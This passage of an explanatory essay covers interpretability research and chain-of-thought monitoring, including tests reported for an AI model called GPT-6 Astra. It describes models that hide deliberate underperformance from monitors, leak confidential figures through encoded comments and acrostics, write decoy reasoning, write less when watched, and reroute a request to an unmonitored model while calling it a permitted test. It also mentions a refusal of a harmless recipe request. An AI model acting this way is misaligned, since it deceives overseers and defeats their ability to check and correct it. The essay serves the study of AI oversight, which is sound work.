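To test whether the vectors affect behaviour, Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between pairs of 64 activities and turned the choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. They then added an emotion vector while the model processed half of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised the ratings of those activities by 212 points on average, enough to increase an activity's chance of being chosen from 50% to 77%. Adding "hostile" lowered them by 303 points, enough to reduce that chance from 50% to 15%. Across 35 vectors, the effect closely matched how strongly each emotion had correlated with the model's preferences before the intervention. They also report that the vectors influence how often the model flatters users, cheats on tasks and resorts to blackmail.

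None of this shows that Claude feels anything, and the researchers say so. They use the term "functional emotions" for behaviour that resembles that of a person feeling an emotion and that depends on these internal representations. The vectors mostly tracked whichever emotion was relevant to the words being processed, whether it belonged to the user, a character or the assistant, and the researchers found no lasting mood. A probe they trained to detect a speaker's persistent emotional state worked on its own test data but gave meaningless results on ordinary documents.

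Like other probes, these vectors can only detect states that somebody thought to name. The search for unlabelled knowledge in AlphaZero didn't have this limit, because it started from the program's choices.

### New words for machine concepts

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that familiar words can mislead even when they seem to fit. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI found a neuron whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the sentiment neuron. The name suggests that the network has the human concept of sentiment, so people stop looking for how the network's concept differs. A new word would remind them that they still have to find out what it means.

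The method adds one word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only the vector that represents it. The training data are pairs of answers to prompts that contain the new word, with one answer marked as better. The word comes to mean whatever makes the better answer more likely. Because nothing else in the model changes, the model behaves as before when the word is absent.

They tried this on Google's Gemma model in three ways:

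- **Length.** Gemma never met a request for 400–600 or 600–1,000 words on the test prompts. With a new word in place of "ensure", many more of its answers did.
- **Variety.** Asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always chose 5 or 7, so even after 100 guesses it had only about a 20% chance of hitting a randomly chosen target. Random guessing reaches 69% after ten. A new word for "different from before" made the guesses much more varied.
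- **Quality.** They trained a word on answers that Gemma itself had scored highly or poorly. Asked for an answer that was "extremely" this word, Gemma produced ones that it scored at 3.8 out of 5 on average. For "extremely not", the average was 3.2.

The third test is the only one in which people might learn something from the machine. In its most interesting result, Gemma was asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not" the new word, and it refused on the grounds that it couldn't provide unsafe recipes. A person would expect a bad recipe. Gemma often gave refusals its lowest scores, so what counts as a bad answer for Gemma seems to include a refusal. Using the plain word "good" would have hidden this.

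The scores differ by only 0.6, and we would need a comparison with the ordinary word "good" to see how much the new word adds. Hewitt and colleagues showed that a model can use such words. It would take a separate test to show whether people can learn what the words mean and then predict the model better.

One objection is that existing words are enough if people use more of them. Natural language autoencoders rely on this when they describe an activation in a few hundred tokens. Hewitt and colleagues agree that a long description may always be possible, but reply that people couldn't easily think or talk about houses if they had to describe a house each time instead of using the word. This is a good argument that having a word is convenient, but it doesn't show that anything is impossible to say without one, and the grandmasters' comments suggest that quite a lot can be said.

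### What a longer list can fix

If a list lacks a category that people can recognise, such as pain or mild unease, adding a word for it solves the problem from then on. Adding words works less well for a gradient. Suppose distress runs from 0 to 10 and the system divides it into equal bands, recording each as its midpoint. The recorded value can be off by up to 2.5 points with two bands and by up to 0.5 with ten. More bands reduce the error but never eliminate it, and two patients with nearly the same distress still get different labels if they fall on either side of a boundary. A single number labelled "distress" avoids this, so the problem is the sharp categories rather than labelling itself.

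People can add labels to an extendable vocabulary, but only for distinctions they have noticed. Designers can still look for signs of the ones they have missed. They could train one model on the labelled scores alone to predict which response helped the patient, and another on the scores plus an unlabelled latent vector. If the second predicts clearly better on new data, the vector contains useful information that the labels leave out. Carers could then review the episodes where the two models' predictions differ most and try to work out what those episodes have in common.

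## Written reasoning and latent reasoning in language models

A language model can describe a patient in sentences instead of choosing from a list of labels. Before answering, current models often write hundreds or thousands of tokens of working, known as a chain of thought, and then continue from that text. If a carer asks whether to visit, the model might write that the patient has got up three times since midnight, that pain would explain this, and that he may have missed his evening tablet. This text is part of the model's state, and the carer can read it.

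The word "pain" in a model's written reasoning isn't a labelled state in the same sense as "distressed, bedroom". The designers of the 24-state system fixed both what that label means and what the system does with it. People fixed the ordinary meaning of "pain", but training determines what a language model does after writing the word. After writing "pain", the model could recommend company, or it could recommend medicine because of something it never wrote down.

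### How a token gets back into the model

Take a model with 60 layers and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. At each position in the text, the layers turn an input vector x into a final vector h. The model uses h to give every token a probability, draws one token, and looks up that token's input vector in a table:

xₜ₊₁ = E(token), with token ~ softmax(W hₜ)

Here W turns h into 100,000 scores, softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and E is the table.

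Suppose a model gives "pain" a probability of 0.6 and "grief" 0.4, then samples "pain". The next input vector is the same as if "pain" had had a probability of 1. Some information about the original probabilities can remain, because each layer also has access to vectors that lower layers computed at earlier positions. But a result from layer 60 can get back to layer 1 only as a token.

A 60-layer model can run a calculation through at most 60 layers in sequence before it writes anything. If it writes 200 tokens, the calculation can run through 200 × 60 = 12,000 layers, but it has to pass through a readable token after every 60.

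Latent reasoning removes that requirement by feeding back the vector itself:

xₜ₊₁ = hₜ

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) introduced this method, called Coconut, in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. They trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on problems with written solutions. Then they removed the written steps one at a time, starting with the first, and had the model feed vectors back into itself in their place. The table shows accuracy, with the average number of tokens or vectors generated in brackets.

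| Method | School maths | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 42.9% (25) | 77.5% (49) |
| Coconut | 34.1% (8) | 97.0% (14) |
| Steps removed gradually, no vectors fed back | 21.6% (2) | 95.5% (8) |

In Hao and colleagues' own comparison, the model solved almost as many logic puzzles without vectors as with them, so most of the gain on these puzzles probably came from gradually removing the written steps. They suggest that vectors help with planning because a vector can keep several possible next steps open, while a token commits the model to one, but this could account for only a little of the gain. In school maths, the vectors added about 12 points, but written steps still worked better.

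A second approach keeps the written tokens and adds computation between them by running the same layers several times. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), Geiping, McLeish and colleagues trained a 3.5-billion-parameter model that improved on reasoning tests as they added loops, up to the computing load of a 50-billion-parameter model. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), Zhu, Wang and colleagues report that looped models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters matched ordinary models with up to 12 billion. Their models run through the layers four times, so the larger one does roughly as much arithmetic per token as a 10-billion-parameter model, and the saving is mostly in memory.

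### Seventeen bits and 65,536 bits

A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂ 100,000, or about 17 bits. A vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers takes up 65,536 bits, as much as about 3,900 tokens. This comparison greatly exaggerates the difference in how much information text and vectors convey.

The model computes the vector from the text it has received. If the question is 40 tokens long, there are at most 100,000⁴⁰ possible questions, so the vector can carry at most about 664 bits of information, however much memory it takes up. Feeding the vector back into the model allows more processing, but it doesn't raise that limit or add facts about the patient.

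Later layers also have to be able to tell two vectors apart. A difference in the sixteenth bit of one number will usually have no effect on what the model does. If the noise is as wide as the signal, each number carries half a bit, as given earlier, and the whole vector carries 2,048 bits. Some of those bits may be in a form that the next layers never learned to use.

Text also carries less information than it could. A token with a 90% probability of coming next carries only 0.15 bits. Yu and colleagues write in their survey that most tokens in a chain of thought keep the text grammatical and coherent but add little substance.

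The vector probably still carries much more information than a single token. Whether that helps depends on the task, as it did with the 24 labelled states.

### The case for leaving text behind

Yu and colleagues give two more arguments for reasoning in vectors. Reasoning in text forces the model to convert its state into a token at every step, even when nobody needs to see the intermediate result. It also makes the work sequential, since each token needs a full pass through the network and a calculation over the whole vocabulary. They see the same benefits when a model combines text with images and when several models work together, because one model can pass vectors to another without putting them into words.

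Converting a vector into a token takes little computation. Scoring 100,000 tokens from 4,096 numbers takes about 410 million multiplications, while a pass through an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 8 billion. Coconut also produces its vectors one at a time, because each requires its own pass through the model. Latent reasoning therefore saves time mainly if it takes fewer steps, as it did in Coconut's tests.

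The argument about lost detail is stronger. A patient's cry may be hard to describe, and a model that has to write "he sounds upset" before continuing may lose detail it needs. However, an ordinary model can use the vectors it stored while processing the sound, so it doesn't depend on that sentence alone.

### The case for keeping reasoning in text

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argue that written reasoning gives people an unusual chance to notice harmful intentions before a model acts on them. They give two reasons to expect the text to be informative. On sufficiently hard tasks, a model has to write out its reasoning because its layers can't do enough processing in one pass. On easier tasks, it may do so anyway because it learned the tendency from human text.

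"Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety" describes the opportunity to monitor a model's written reasoning as fragile. Training that rewards only correct answers may make the reasoning less readable, and training that penalises bad thoughts may teach a model to hide them. A latent architecture could let a model reason without writing anything. The paper recommends that developers measure how much a monitor can learn from a model's reasoning, publish the results, and consider them when choosing how to train and build models.

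OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) that shows how written reasoning can help explain a model's actions. In simulated hacking challenges, the model often asked the user for permission to take certain actions, and sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies. In some of these cases, its written reasoning showed that it had recognised the replies as automated. An investigator who saw only its actions might have thought it had honestly mistaken the replies for the user's permission.

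### Looped layers in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that part of the model uses looped layers, also known as recurrent depth, and that some of its reasoning steps are no longer in natural language. It also reported that safety experts feared the use of looped layers would make people lose the ability to monitor how AI agents reason sooner.

Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, thinks this description is misleading. Looping adds hidden computation before each token, as ordinary layers do, and doesn't by itself suppress the written reasoning. A looped model may need to write fewer intermediate steps, but so may a larger model without loops.

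Looping seems to differ from Coconut in how much processing it allows between written tokens. Running 20 layers three times gives the same depth as 60 separate layers, while Coconut can run any number of passes without writing a word. The forum post *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* adds that a looped model has no hidden memory that keeps growing over a whole task, and that extra loops on one token presumably stop helping at some point. It also suggests that OpenAI limited the loops so that Astra's depth isn't much greater than that of existing models. The post still treats looping as a step towards opaque reasoning, but leaves open how large a step it is.

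### How much Astra can do without writing

Astra can solve much harder maths problems than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, without writing any reasoning. AISI gave both models competition maths problems and required them to answer immediately. It estimated that Sol solves half of the problems that take a person 3.6 minutes, while Astra solves half of those that take 30.9 minutes. AISI warns that Astra's figure may be too high if some of the problems were in its training data.

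The increase weakens the first of Korbak and colleagues' reasons. A model's need to write out its reasoning protects people only on tasks too hard for it to do silently. By this measure, the limit on what a model can do silently rose more than eightfold between two models.

Anthropic has found a similar change. Lindsey writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is "much more capable" than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words.

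Astra can also control what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI gave models test questions and told them to follow a rule in their reasoning, such as avoiding certain keywords or using only lowercase letters. AISI ran its own version of the test.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems solved half the time without writing | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Instructions about its reasoning obeyed (OpenAI, texts of 750–1,250 tokens) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
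| Instructions about its reasoning obeyed (AISI) | 48% | 93% |

In one example, Astra was told to think about anything except the question, which asked for the official known as the "masked man on the white horse". It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then gave the right answer. Its written reasoning was readable but had nothing to do with how it found the answer. Recall questions like this one need little reasoning, but the example shows that a model can write clear text while the computation that produces its answer happens in the vectors between tokens.

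OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes didn't cause the difference in control, and fairly confident that it didn't directly reward or penalise the content of the reasoning. Control increased during reinforcement learning, along with the ability to work without writing. Looping is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the greater control, but it could still have contributed to the silent maths results, which OpenAI's statement doesn't cover.

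### What monitors missed

To measure monitorability, OpenAI has a second model answer a question about what Astra did, such as whether a hint changed its answer or whether it cheated on a coding task. This monitor may see only the reasoning, only the actions and final output, or everything. The score, g-mean², is

(share of true cases detected) × (share of other cases correctly cleared)

A monitor that detects 80% of cheating and clears 90% of honest work scores 0.72, and one that accuses everybody scores 0.

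Monitors given only the reasoning did worse on Astra than on Sol for most text lengths. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote less, and more often wrote nothing or almost nothing. The gap narrowed when Astra wrote at length. Monitors given everything also generally did worse on Astra.

The remaining gap is more worrying. In two sets of tests, including one with health questions that involve a patient's opinion, changing the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. A carer could agree with each step of that reasoning and never learn that the patient's own guess had influenced the answer. Somebody would have to rerun the question without the guess to find out.

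Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol, but in one task this was because Astra was worse at hiding what it leaked. Both models leaked the same confidential figures, Astra usually in conspicuous encoded comments and Sol through subtler methods such as acrostics.

OpenAI also told the models to do badly on purpose in a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9% for both. When it then told them to hide this as well, a monitor looking for deliberate failure in the written reasoning still caught nearly all of Sol's cases but fewer than 11% of Astra's. The first layer of OpenAI's regular monitoring system, which saw the full record, caught almost none from either model. A wrong answer to a multiple-choice question looks the same whether the model didn't know or was pretending, so the answers couldn't reveal deliberate failure when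 the written reasoning omitted it.

In another experiment, OpenAI told Astra to break into a decoy server but did not tell it to hide anything. A monitor that saw only the written reasoning detected every successful attack. When the prompt also mentioned that a monitor could see the reasoning, Astra wrote much less, and some successful attacks included no written reasoning. The monitor missed some of these successful attacks, but a monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught them all.

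These tests mostly measure what Astra can do under instruction, not how often it hides things in ordinary use. OpenAI released the model partly because it misbehaved less in other tests. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. Since those flags came from a monitor, and Astra is harder to monitor, missed cases could explain some of the difference. They probably don't explain most of it, because serious actions such as deleting data or disabling a monitoring system are usually visible without the reasoning.

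### Problems too hard to solve silently

One result supports keeping reasoning in text. OpenAI asked the models to do ordinary programming work while secretly solving a maths problem and hiding the answer in their code. OpenAI chose problems for which Astra normally writes 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. Astra solved some of them, but a monitor with access to everything always detected the maths.

OpenAI concludes that Astra can't conceal long reasoning inside text about something else, so the danger is probably greatest for harmful acts that take little thought. Korbak and colleagues' argument predicts this pattern. The experiment doesn't show that longer plans are safe in general, because the monitor was set up to look for irrelevant maths. In a separate sabotage test, Astra rerouted a request to an unmonitored copy of a model and described the change as a permitted test. Even a specialised monitor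 with the full record didn't rate this suspicious enough to flag.

The text also has to stay readable. AISI found that Astra's reasoning was more compressed than earlier models' and had more unclear phrases, though people could generally follow it. Outside auditors may not get the text at all. AISI planned to monitor hacking tests using the reasoning summaries that OpenAI supplies to users, but on long runs up to 80% of those summaries were missing.

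OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the findings show the importance of auditing techniques that go beyond written reasoning. Monitors that read internal vectors are one candidate, and a model can't evade them by writing less. In the system card, OpenAI also says it won't accept a further decline in monitoring beyond a certain limit unless it has new ways to show that its models are aligned, and it promises more detail in the coming months. Outsiders can check whether OpenAI keeps to that limit only if it publishes the limit and its test before measuring the next model.
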